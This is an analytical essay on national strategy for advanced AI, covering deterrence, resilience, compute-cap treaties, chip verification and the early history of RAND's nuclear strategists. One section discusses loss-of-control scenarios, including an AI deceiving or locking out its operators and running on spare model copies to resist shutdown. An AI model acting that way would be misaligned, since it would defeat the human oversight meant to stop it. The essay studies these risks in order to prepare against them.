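These forces gave leaders time to think. In November 1979, computers at the American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing. If the United States had expected to lose all its missiles unless it launched at once, it would have had far more reason to act on the first report. Similarly, a government that expected its AI industry to survive an attack would not have to strike at the first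 sign of one.

The comparison has limits, because a submarine deters by surviving, but an AI industry also has to keep working. A country that lost half its data centres would still have much of its AI, but a rival that lost none might pull ahead.

According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race makes sense only if the United States reaches AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do nothing drastic, the advantage lasts and society copes with the disruption. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%.

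The review also describes two proposed agencies, one to speed up countermeasures and one to monitor AI abroad, but doubts that new bureaucracies would move faster than existing ones. It argues that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves by criticising MAIM for assuming that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI, while relying on spies for early warning of dangerous military uses. This objection is only partly right. A drone swarm has to leave the factory and go on exercises, where satellites and informants can see it, but a new cyber weapon may give no such warning.

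### Jackson's long race

Jackson thinks the country that manages AI's accidents best could overtake the one that develops advanced AI first. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that serious accidents are inevitable. One of Perrow's main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. Jackson expects similar accidents when companies connect AI agents to systems that are already complicated. He cites a Deloitte survey of companies using AI, in which only one in five had mature rules for governing autonomous agents.

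He compares AI accidents to fires, which may stay small or spread to people who did nothing to start them. In the mildest of his four scenarios, the fires are small and the benefits of AI far exceed the damage. In the worst, the damage is close to catastrophic but short of human extinction. In the two middle scenarios, the benefits are slightly larger or slightly smaller than the damage.

Jackson illustrates the two middle cases with a runner-up that gets the technology late but suffers 5% less damage than the winner. To use made-up numbers, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the winner starts three years earlier.

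| Winner's yearly damage | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Time for the runner-up to catch up after it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 540 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 60 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | about 7 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | ahead from the start |

The runner-up overtakes within a reasonable time only if accidents consume most of what AI produces. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when damage is low, though he thinks it would still help. A country could also gain much more than 5%, for example by learning from the leader's mistakes, and it would not have to pay off the leader's development costs.

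The calculation assumes that both countries eventually get equal benefits from AI. Jackson thinks a monopoly would probably erode, and the short lag between American and Chinese models since 2025 supports his view. But if the leader's AI kept improving itself, its benefits would grow each year, and a 5% saving on accidents would not close the gap.

Jackson notes that American, Chinese and European plans all mention AI risks, but none treats managing them as a source of national advantage. His argument gives officials who care only about competition a reason to pay for safety. They would be most likely to fund measures that benefit their own country, such as backup systems for hospitals, and less likely to prevent damage that falls mostly on others.

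Mazarr also expects a long contest. In an interview for RAND's *Expert Insights*, he agreed with the interviewer that it was mainly social, not technological, and said this was partly a lesson from earlier industrial transformations. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing AI strategies and devised six archetypal ones to help Americans think about a comprehensive plan. They saw the Trump administration's AI plan as a set of short- and medium-term steps that left this larger task undone. They also recommended some "no-regret steps" that would be worth taking under any of the strategies.

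### If progress is very fast

Mazarr's plan depends on gradual AI progress, and he admits that crossing a single profound threshold could change his assessment. Delaney partly supports this assumption, writing that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. Delaney also doubts that even a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. In his example, tiny drones block missile launchers with small explosions, but dozens of warheads might still work.

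Few of the strategists' measures would help if an intelligence recursion took only days or weeks, as Abecassis thinks it might. The unsigned review makes this its main objection to Rideout, arguing that a country might survive the transition but become strategically irrelevant. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures would have to keep pace with a rival whose research was accelerating, and people can't build factories or disperse data centres in a few weeks. Anything the country had not finished beforehand would come too late, so it would depend on its nuclear weapons. Rideout therefore works in a fast transition only if Fearon is right that these weapons would still protect the country.

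A fast transition would also weaken promises of restraint. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but end up sabotaging each other. Later versions include repeated dealings between the two countries, which can make cooperation easier to sustain.

For example, suppose each country gains 3 points a year while both hold back and 1 point a year while both sabotage. A country that breaks the truce gains 5 points in the first year, and both sabotage from then on. If the contest has a 90% chance of continuing each year, keeping the truce is worth 30 points on average and breaking it is worth 14. If the chance is only 40%, because each side expects a winner soon, keeping the truce is worth 5 points and breaking it about 5.7. A truce that would otherwise hold can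 therefore fail if both sides expect the contest to end soon.

### If leaders panic

Mazarr expects leaders to stay calm because they will see that progress is gradual. But governments can misjudge a rival for years. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many American politicians believed the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but Congress had already paid for a large missile programme.

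In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) start from the premise that events will probably overtake leaders. Before the attacks of September 11, George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad, and Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions began. In such cases, they write, officials could foresee many of the underlying forces but had not planned for the worst form those forces might take. Chorev and Predd want the government to prepare now for an AI crisis, whether or not its leaders believe the more dramatic forecasts, because ideas that seem unnecessary today could soon seem urgent.

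RAND runs games in which officials and experts practise this. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes hundreds of "Day After" simulations. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* describes six games in which players took part in a meeting of the president's security advisers. They learned from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. The scenario tests the strategists' proposals well because it gives leaders both a reason to panic and a deadline.

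A promise not to attack would be under the most strain in such a crisis. Mazarr's resilience measures would hold up better, because a frightened leader can't easily undo years of dispersal and backup systems. But they would mostly ease the fear of an attack on the country's AI. Players in this game would also have to worry that China would get AGI first, which protecting American data centres would not prevent. Mazarr's answer is to stay close enough to China that no report of its progress is alarming, so a lot depends on how credible American intelligence on that progress is.

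### If an AI escapes control

Mueller sets aside the possibility of AI seizing weapons on a large scale and starting wars, calling it unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. Jackson focuses on harm short of human extinction. Mazarr goes further and expects some AI models to cause harm without anyone directing them to. He notes that some people saw a warning in Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In a later book chapter (*AI as Strategist*, 2026), he adds that some of the supposed agents were people, though many of the exchanges were genuine.

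RAND has also used its games to test how officials would respond to a loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants concluded that a successful response would depend on what the government had built beforehand. They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

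In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies the loss of control itself, also recommends resilience. He criticizes researchers for concentrating almost entirely on prevention. He separates cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they never could. For the second kind, he wants immediate investment to shrink the AI's "attack surface", the set of places where it could break into other systems. Mazarr's improvements to computer security would also shrink it.

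Protecting AI from a foreign attack could also make an escaped AI harder to stop. Concealed data centres with their own power supplies would be harder for a rival to disable, but also harder for the government to find and switch off if an AI had deceived or locked out their operators. Spare copies of a model would help a company recover from sabotage, but would give an escaped AI more places to run. A government could require a shutdown system that works independently of the AI and the company's ordinary network, but it would have to protect that system from foreign saboteurs too.

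Hendrycks and Khoja could object that Mazarr's promise not to attack would give up the main check on a reckless project abroad. Even if sabotage is as risky as Mazarr thinks, he still needs a way to stop a foreign laboratory that is about to lose control of its AI, and neither resilience at home nor a promise of restraint provides one.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two sets of concerns in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. Their group includes Edward Geist, whose work on hiding nuclear forces supports Fearon's argument. They argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives, and that building the institutions to protect that control requires enough stability among rival states. Resilience and reassurance could help provide that stability, but someone would still have to use the time it allowed to make AI controllable.

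## Pause and compute treaties and the realist objections

Mazarr, Mueller and Jackson would let AI development continue and try to stop it from causing a war or a disaster. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI want governments to halt it by treaty. A government that signed would have to believe that its rivals had stopped too, and strategists know of many cases in which a rival had not. Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues broadly agree, according to its editors, that traditional arms control does not suit AGI.

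### What the treaties would ban

In 2023 Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was pointless because making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more. Extracts posted under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* describe the moratorium he proposed. Governments would shut down every large cluster of AI chips, track every chip sold, and limit the compute used for training, lowering the limit over the years as algorithms became more efficient. Armed forces would get no exemption. He considered one for systems trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped it immediately if it complicated the issue.

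He was willing to have data centres bombed even in countries outside the agreement, and he wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. One commenter on the forum objected that attacking countries that had never signed a treaty did not enforce it. Another replied that a state that violated the ban on biological weapons could also expect retaliation, whether or not it had signed, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come before bombs.

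Yudkowsky's threat would be easier to carry out against a small country than against China or the United States. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, but no country bombed it in response.

The preamble to the draft *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* compares the risks of AI to those of nuclear war and uncontrolled pandemics, and says that nobody should create human-level AI until the international community is confident of controlling it.

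MIRI's governance team worked out the terms in more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another model with that much compute, though people could keep using R1 itself. The halt might last for decades.

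MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In the full proposal, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries already demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

Under a cap on training compute, better algorithms can still produce better models. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a training run at the cap in three years would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

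The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without binding anyone else, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would therefore offer others security and access to AI for permitted uses if they joined, and impose economic sanctions on those that refused.

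### Finding the chips

To verify all this, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices built into them might report how the chips were being used. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

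DeepSeek's figures suggest that a training run at the limit would need about 700,000 chip-hours, a quarter of the 2.8 million behind R1. Sixteen chips would take five years to do that, but 320 chips, costing about $10 million, would take three months. A cheating government could hide 320 chips in a warehouse. A run 100 times larger would need 32,000 chips to finish in the same time and would use as much electricity as a town, which is much harder to hide.

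Inspectors would probably miss some small violations and catch large ones. The limit is low enough that a small violation would not bring a country close to superintelligence with today's methods, but this margin for error would shrink as algorithms improved.

### Fear of cheating

Realists expect states to cheat when they would benefit. Aschenbrenner rejected an AI treaty for this reason. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, say an agreement on AI can work only if a cheater cannot keep a secret lead for long and cannot gain much from it. Brundage accepts that each side would worry about cheating, so he wants a system of verification.

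A made-up example shows how reliable verification must be. Suppose a state that cheats gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 30 if its rivals catch it, perhaps because they cut off trade. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected gain and loss are both 7.5, so inspectors must catch cheating more than 25% of the time to deter it. If the state instead values undetected cheating at 1,000 because the secret project might produce superintelligence, they must catch it more than 97% of the time.

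### Fear that the rival gains more

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states may reject a deal that benefits both sides if it benefits a rival more, because the rival could later use its extra strength against them. Politicians and executives talk about AI in these terms. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg's call for measures that speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. Applying Grieco's argument to a compute cap is an inference from realist theory, however, and Vaynman and Volpe base their case against AI treaties on other grounds.

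By that reasoning, a cap would hurt the United States more than China. American companies have the best models and far more chips, and a cap would stop them from using those chips to pull further ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement.

Negotiators have dealt with this problem before by writing the inequality into the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Britain and the United States each keep five tons of battleships for every three of Japan's. An AI treaty could let the United States run existing models on more chips than China. But Japan came to resent its share and left the naval agreements in 1936, and China might not accept a permanently smaller share either.

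The political scientist Robert Powell replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains matter most when a state could use them to win a war. If Fearon is right that AGI would not let anyone conquer a nuclear-armed rival, Washington and Beijing have less reason to worry about small differences in what each gains from a treaty.

### The lack of an enforcer

Realists also point out that no authority above states can make them keep their promises. Rendall and colleagues apply this to AI, writing that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners on safety, but that this is difficult across national borders. They add that proposals for international control of AI face some of the same obstacles as efforts to control atomic energy did.

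The best-known attempt at atomic control failed partly over enforcement. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority run all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was operating, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto.

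The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness. The two governments that would run it are also the two most capable of breaking it, and sanctions that might discipline a middle-sized country would have less effect on either of them. If one cheated, the other's most credible response would be to restart its own programme.

Brundage would respond to violations in steps. In his chapter of the volume with Kreps and colleagues, a country that broke agreed safety standards or left the inspection system could lose access to new chips, or suppliers could switch off the ones it had. Trade sanctions could follow, and military action in extreme cases. He distinguishes such action from a preventive strike because the target would have broken a known rule. But American companies and their partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply most of the world's advanced chips.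 Cutting off supplies would hurt China far more than the United States, so Beijing would see enforcement as a threat.

States have sometimes corrected violations without an enforcer. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Soviet officials denied the violation for years, but in 1989, when they wanted better relations and new treaties, they admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down. The United States could insist on a correction because it had seen the radar, which is why so much of the argument about AI concerns inspection.

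### The trade-off between inspection and secrecy

In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to agree to spend less and end up equally secure. But inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, and the same information can help a rival attack it. If no level of inspection can prove compliance without making the state too vulnerable, both sides keep arming even though they would prefer to stop.

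They test this on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq shows why a host might fear inspectors. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection teams there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. American and British aircraft had bombed some of those forces' buildings a few weeks earlier.

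In the example above, inspections had to catch more than 25% of violations. If the host loses 3 from the secrets these inspections expose and gains 4 from the treaty, it comes out 1 ahead and the treaty can hold. If it loses 6, it comes out 2 behind and will refuse the inspections, however much it wants the arms race to end. Weaker inspections might expose less, but they would no longer deter cheating.

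Vaynman and Volpe extended the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They asked how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. A warship looks different from a cargo ship, so outsiders can often count a navy's ships from a distance. The purpose of nuclear material is harder to judge by eye, but countries handle it in a few dedicated plants, and an inspector in a power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

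They place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control because it combines both problems. The same model may plan deliveries for a supermarket and supplies for an army, and it sits inside systems that a government wants to hide for other reasons. In their chapter of the volume, they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because its inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models.

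Negotiators had already faced the problem of verification with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and governments spent years negotiating a system of laboratory visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement, arguing that it would expose biodefence work and trade secrets without reliably catching cheats.

### What inspectors would need to see

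The dead-zone argument applies best to rules that allow civilian AI and restrict military AI. Yudkowsky's proposed ban and the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would cover all large training runs, whoever orders them. An inspector would need to know how many operations the chips had performed, not whether a model was civilian, and that count reveals much less than the model itself.

This makes only part of Vaynman and Volpe's case weaker than it looks, because some of the chips would be in secret military data centres, and merely learning where those are would help an attacker.

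Brundage thinks outsiders can count computing power well enough to base an agreement on it, because large data centres are hard to hide and only a few companies can make the chips. In the same volume, Vaynman and Volpe write that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories, citing DeepSeek's success despite export controls. Brundage has the stronger argument, because DeepSeek's chips probably predated the ban on selling them.

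MIRI had reached a similar conclusion in April 2025, when Abecassis suggested that states set their red lines at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because rivals could monitor both. He accepted that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Brundage also describes a way to account for chips after they have been sold. A chip can do only so many calculations a second. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and what it used most of them for, they can work out how much "dark compute" is left. The accounting would have to be very precise to enforce a low limit. If a country had a million chips and inspectors could explain the use of 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 could complete a run at the 10²⁴ limit in about three days. They would need almost ten months for a run 100 times larger.

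Brundage cites a 2025 Oxford report by Ben Harack and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, as evidence that verification could work without exposing secrets. He hopes that special hardware could certify facts about an AI system without revealing the rest of it. Brundage and Scher both co-wrote the report, so it is not independent support for either of them.

In his 2023 paper *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with AI agreements need be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation would include developing ways to check chips without exposing private information, and setting up an incomplete inspection system early so that governments could extend it quickly.

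Under the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived for years outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, which still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The inspectors could use an X-ray machine to see part of the missile inside its container instead of opening every container. The image showed enough to tell the two missiles apart and little else. In the example's terms, such a machine might cut the cost of inspection from 6 to 3.

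AI research done by AI would be harder to check. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to start by finding out whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. But an existing model could be inventing a better algorithm, and from outside this may look like answering customers' questions. To enforce the ban on research, inspectors might have to read what the models were writing, which would bring back the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The problem grows as models get better at research, and Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI could weaken their scheme.

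### Fear of losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that no state would benefit if a rival lost control of a superintelligence. The United States had a similar interest in the safety of Soviet nuclear weapons, and during the Cold War it shared information about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of a warhead.

This fear also reduces what a state can expect to gain by cheating. Suppose a state values a superintelligence it controls at 100 and one that escapes at −100. If it is 55% sure of keeping control, secretly building one is worth 10 on average, the same gain as in the earlier example, so a detection rate just over 25% would deter it. If it is 90% sure, cheating is worth 80, and inspectors must catch it more than 73% of the time. If it is only 50% sure, cheating is worth nothing on average, and it will keep to the treaty without inspectors. A treaty would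 therefore be easier between governments that had accepted the AI-risk community's warnings about control than between governments that had accepted Aschenbrenner's claims about dominance.

Fear would also make the treaty more valuable. If it were worth 8 to the host instead of 4, the host could accept inspections that harmed it by 6.

Rendall and colleagues do not conclude that a moratorium would work, because they doubt that states would accept the monitoring and expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research and in each country publishing what it learns. A solution to the control problem would help whichever country built superintelligence first, and countries could share it without inspections.

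Abecassis compares MIRI's agreement to a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies within weeks of the German invasion in 1941. Their alliance also shows how little trust such a coalition requires, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs was spying for Moscow at the time. It fell apart soon after Germany's defeat. The danger from AI would not end with a surrender, but governments might disagree about whether it had passed.

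### The AI cartel

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an alternative to limiting AI itself. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Rivals could then see one another's military build-ups and still negotiate limits on particular weapons.

They cite rockets as a case in which governments made two uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos, so they would survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground, where they could carry heavier loads. Both choices made the missiles easier to identify, though neither was meant to help arms control.

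The cartel could require military AI to carry a cryptographic mark, run on separate chips or networks, or reach decisions by steps that people can follow. Members would audit one another and make the rules a condition of selling military AI to other countries. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members, including the United States and Russia, agree on conditions for nuclear exports.

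Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies would join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Governments buy a lot of AI and could refuse to buy from firms that did not meet the standard. Vaynman and Volpe think a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would not be enough, because other countries and private companies have too much influence over how AI spreads.

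The cartel addresses the strategists' worry that states will arm in secret, but not the AI-risk community's main fear, because a company could train a superintelligence for civilian use without breaking any rule. Even for weapons, an army may not want its AI to be easy to recognise, since the features that identify it to an inspector may also identify it to an enemy.

Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel would become impossible if the first country to reach AGI could use it to eliminate its rivals. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, both the treaty and the more modest cartel would fail.

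### Moves towards a slowdown in 2026

Scher and colleagues still wrote in the July 2026 conference version of their paper that the political will for an agreement did not exist. Two months later, some of the people building the most powerful models were asking for a slowdown.

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

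This counts a little against the pessimists, because companies with valuable secrets volunteered to admit outsiders. But an invited evaluator is much less threatening than an inspector working for a rival government. Admitting evaluators also does not slow a company down. The commitment left out coordinating the pace of development, which realists would expect to be the hardest step because each company would have to trust its competitors to slow down too.

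Rendall and colleagues cite reports from the following days that Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI.

Washington nevertheless agreed to the dialogue with China later that month. The incident channel and the planned exchange of testing methods fit the shared interest that Rendall and colleagues describe. They also fit Coe and Vaynman's theory, because neither government has to open a data centre to the other or stop any training. The pessimists' prediction concerned limits that need inspection, and the two governments have announced none. An exchange of chip inventories, with visits to check them, would be much stronger evidence against the theory.

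A first limit on AI might resemble the 1963 test ban. Early that year the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for secret underground nuclear tests, and Nikita Khrushchev, who regarded inspection as spying, offered three. They could not agree on a number, so that summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests alone. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a cap on only the very largest training runs, which need buildings and power supplies that satellites can see. Developers would then have a strong incentive to look for progress in smaller runs and better algorithms. After 1963 the superpowers similarly moved their tests underground, and they carried out more of them than they had before the treaty.

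## The civilians who founded nuclear strategy at RAND

Officials who read Yudkowsky or Aschenbrenner have to decide how far to trust people who have never commanded troops or negotiated a treaty. American generals faced a similar decision in the 1950s, when a small group of civilians at RAND began telling them how to prepare for nuclear war. The civilians won much of the argument. Strategists who criticise the AI-risk community today, including those who say MAIM misuses nuclear doctrine, rely on those civilians' ideas.

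Most of the civilians who founded nuclear strategy worked at RAND at some point. According to RAND's own history of its research on air bases, the organisation began in March 1946, when the Army Air Forces paid the Douglas Aircraft Company to house a group of civilians who would help plan for future wars. RAND became an independent non-profit in 1948, and the Air Force remained its main client for many years.

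### What the founders had studied

In 1946 Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, edited *The Absolute Weapon*, the first book-length study of the atomic age. He wrote there that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and would now be to avert them. Zellen, in a thesis on Brodie's thought, counts him among the first civilian defence intellectuals to enter the military world.

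In his 1949 article "Strategy as a Science", Brodie argued that the military needed help with strategy. Officers spent most of their careers on command and administration, and their schooling in strategy was short. Much of it consisted of "principles of war", such as concentrating one's forces, which were too general to settle a real choice. Brodie worried less that generals would meddle in foreign policy than that they would give poor advice about war. He wanted strategists to borrow from economics, which has methods for choosing between uses of a limited budget. An economist would ask, for example, whether spending the next billion dollars on bombers or on submarines would add more security.

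Albert Wohlstetter trained as a mathematical logician, managed quality control in a wartime factory, and then worked for a company that tried and failed to mass-produce prefabricated houses. His wife Roberta, who worked part-time at RAND and later wrote a well-known study of Pearl Harbor, arranged for him to meet Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division. Hitch hired him as a part-time consultant in 1951.

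Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked on the Marshall Plan and studied bargaining, spent a year at RAND in the late 1950s. He treated threats and promises as moves between opponents who both want to avoid the worst outcome. Herman Kahn, a physicist, did calculations for nuclear weapons before he turned to studying nuclear war. He appalled many readers of *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) by insisting that a war that killed 20 million Americans would be very different from one that killed 100 million, and that the government should plan for the difference.

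### The bomber-basing study

In May 1951 Hitch offered Wohlstetter a question the Air Force had sent to RAND about how the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew America's nuclear bombers, should base itself overseas.

SAC's main bomber would be the B-47, which could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling. Targets in the Soviet industrial heartland were at least 3,300 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of its bombers at 30 bases in the United States in peacetime and move the B-47s to about 70 bases abroad once a war began.

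Wohlstetter worked with two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an engineer, Robert Lutz. They asked which system of bases would leave the United States with the most striking power if the Soviet Union attacked the bases too, rather than just comparing sites and building costs. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, measured the distance from each base to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet air defences, to its sources of supply, and to the Soviet bases from which an attack would come. A base nearer to the Soviet Union shortened the flight for American bombers, but also for the Soviet bombers coming to destroy it.

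The Air Force cared a great deal about how many missions a force could fly in a given time. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, noted that a force based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes as the same force flying from the United States. That advantage disappears if the Soviets destroy 60% of the overseas force before it takes off, since 40% of 2.5 is 1. In *The Wizards of Armageddon*, his 1983 history of RAND's strategists, Fred Kaplan reports the team's estimate that 120 Soviet atomic bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the B-47s parked at overseas bases. At a loss of 80%, the overseas force would fly about half as many strikes as an undamaged one at home.

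The team compared four arrangements:

| Where the bombers operate in wartime | How they reach their targets | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Short flights from bases near the Soviet Union | Too vulnerable to attack |
| Overseas bases further back | Longer flights | Still more vulnerable than any system that operates from the United States |
| American bases | Tankers refuel them in the air | Safer, but so expensive that total striking power falls drastically |
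| American bases | They land briefly overseas to refuel | Most destructive power for the money |

In the fourth system, bombers would spend little time at overseas bases, so an attack on a base would rarely catch them there. To protect bombers at home, the team recommended better radar warning and faster evacuation. It expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground under the existing plan.

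Wohlstetter later described how analysts could make such conclusions more convincing by resolving uncertainties in favour of the system they expected to reject. If that system still did much worse, nobody could blame the result on assumptions biased against it. In the AI debate, Katzke and Futerman argued against Aschenbrenner's project in a similar way.

### How the Air Force received it

In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked the analysts to speed up their work. According to a follow-up RAND study, they finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed the Air Staff and the commands on it extensively. Historians usually put the number of briefings at about 92. The team had to answer objections from some of the officers.

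Many people in SAC disliked the recommendations. Its commander, Curtis LeMay, preferred to send bombers from the United States and refuel them in the air. According to a 1966 history of RAND by the political scientist Bruce Smith, RAND bypassed the staff and took its case to General Thomas White, then acting chief of staff. The Air Force accepted the main conclusions later in 1953.

The study was less decisive than its fame can suggest. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the Air Force's programme already contained many features of the system they preferred and was moving closer to it. From 1957 SAC also bought hundreds of jet tankers for airborne refuelling, which the team had rated too expensive to rely on. The study's lasting effect was that planners could no longer judge a bomber force without asking how much of it would survive an attack.

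LeMay may also have rejected the study's starting point. According to Kaplan, LeMay told a presidential adviser in 1957 that he would know when the Soviets were preparing an attack and would destroy their bombers first. Under that plan, his own bombers would never be caught on the ground. The analysts assumed that the United States would not strike first, a political choice that calculating distances could not settle.

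They soon saw the limits of their own advice. In February 1954, two months before the full study appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) wrote in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such missiles by the end of the decade, and it tested one in August 1957.

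Wohlstetter made the argument public in January 1959 in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which the historian Marc Trachtenberg has called probably the most important article in the history of American strategic thought. Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that having enough nuclear weapons was sufficient for deterrence, since even a country with thousands of bombs could lose its ability to retaliate in a surprise attack. He argued that a country's forces had to meet six conditions: they had to be affordable to run safely in peacetime, survive a surprise attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through its defences and destroy their targets despite whatever protection the enemy had built.

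Officers answered Wohlstetter in public. In *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Major General Dale Smith, who commanded an air division in Okinawa, argued that the Soviets would have to destroy the missiles at overseas bases before launching a general attack. An attack on those bases would then warn the United States, unless the Soviets hit both at once. Wohlstetter thought that timing would not be hard for them. In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, in the same magazine, he added that overseas bases were indispensable for other purposes and that he had written only about their role in supporting the nuclear deterrent.

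### The attack on the defence intellectuals

The quarrel sharpened after 1961, when Robert McNamara became secretary of defense and recruited analysts from RAND. These civilians, who had previously had to persuade the Air Force, could now help cut its budget. Hitch became the Pentagon's comptroller. Another recruit, William Kaufmann, served under seven defense secretaries and wrote many of their speeches and policy memos, according to Li (2016).

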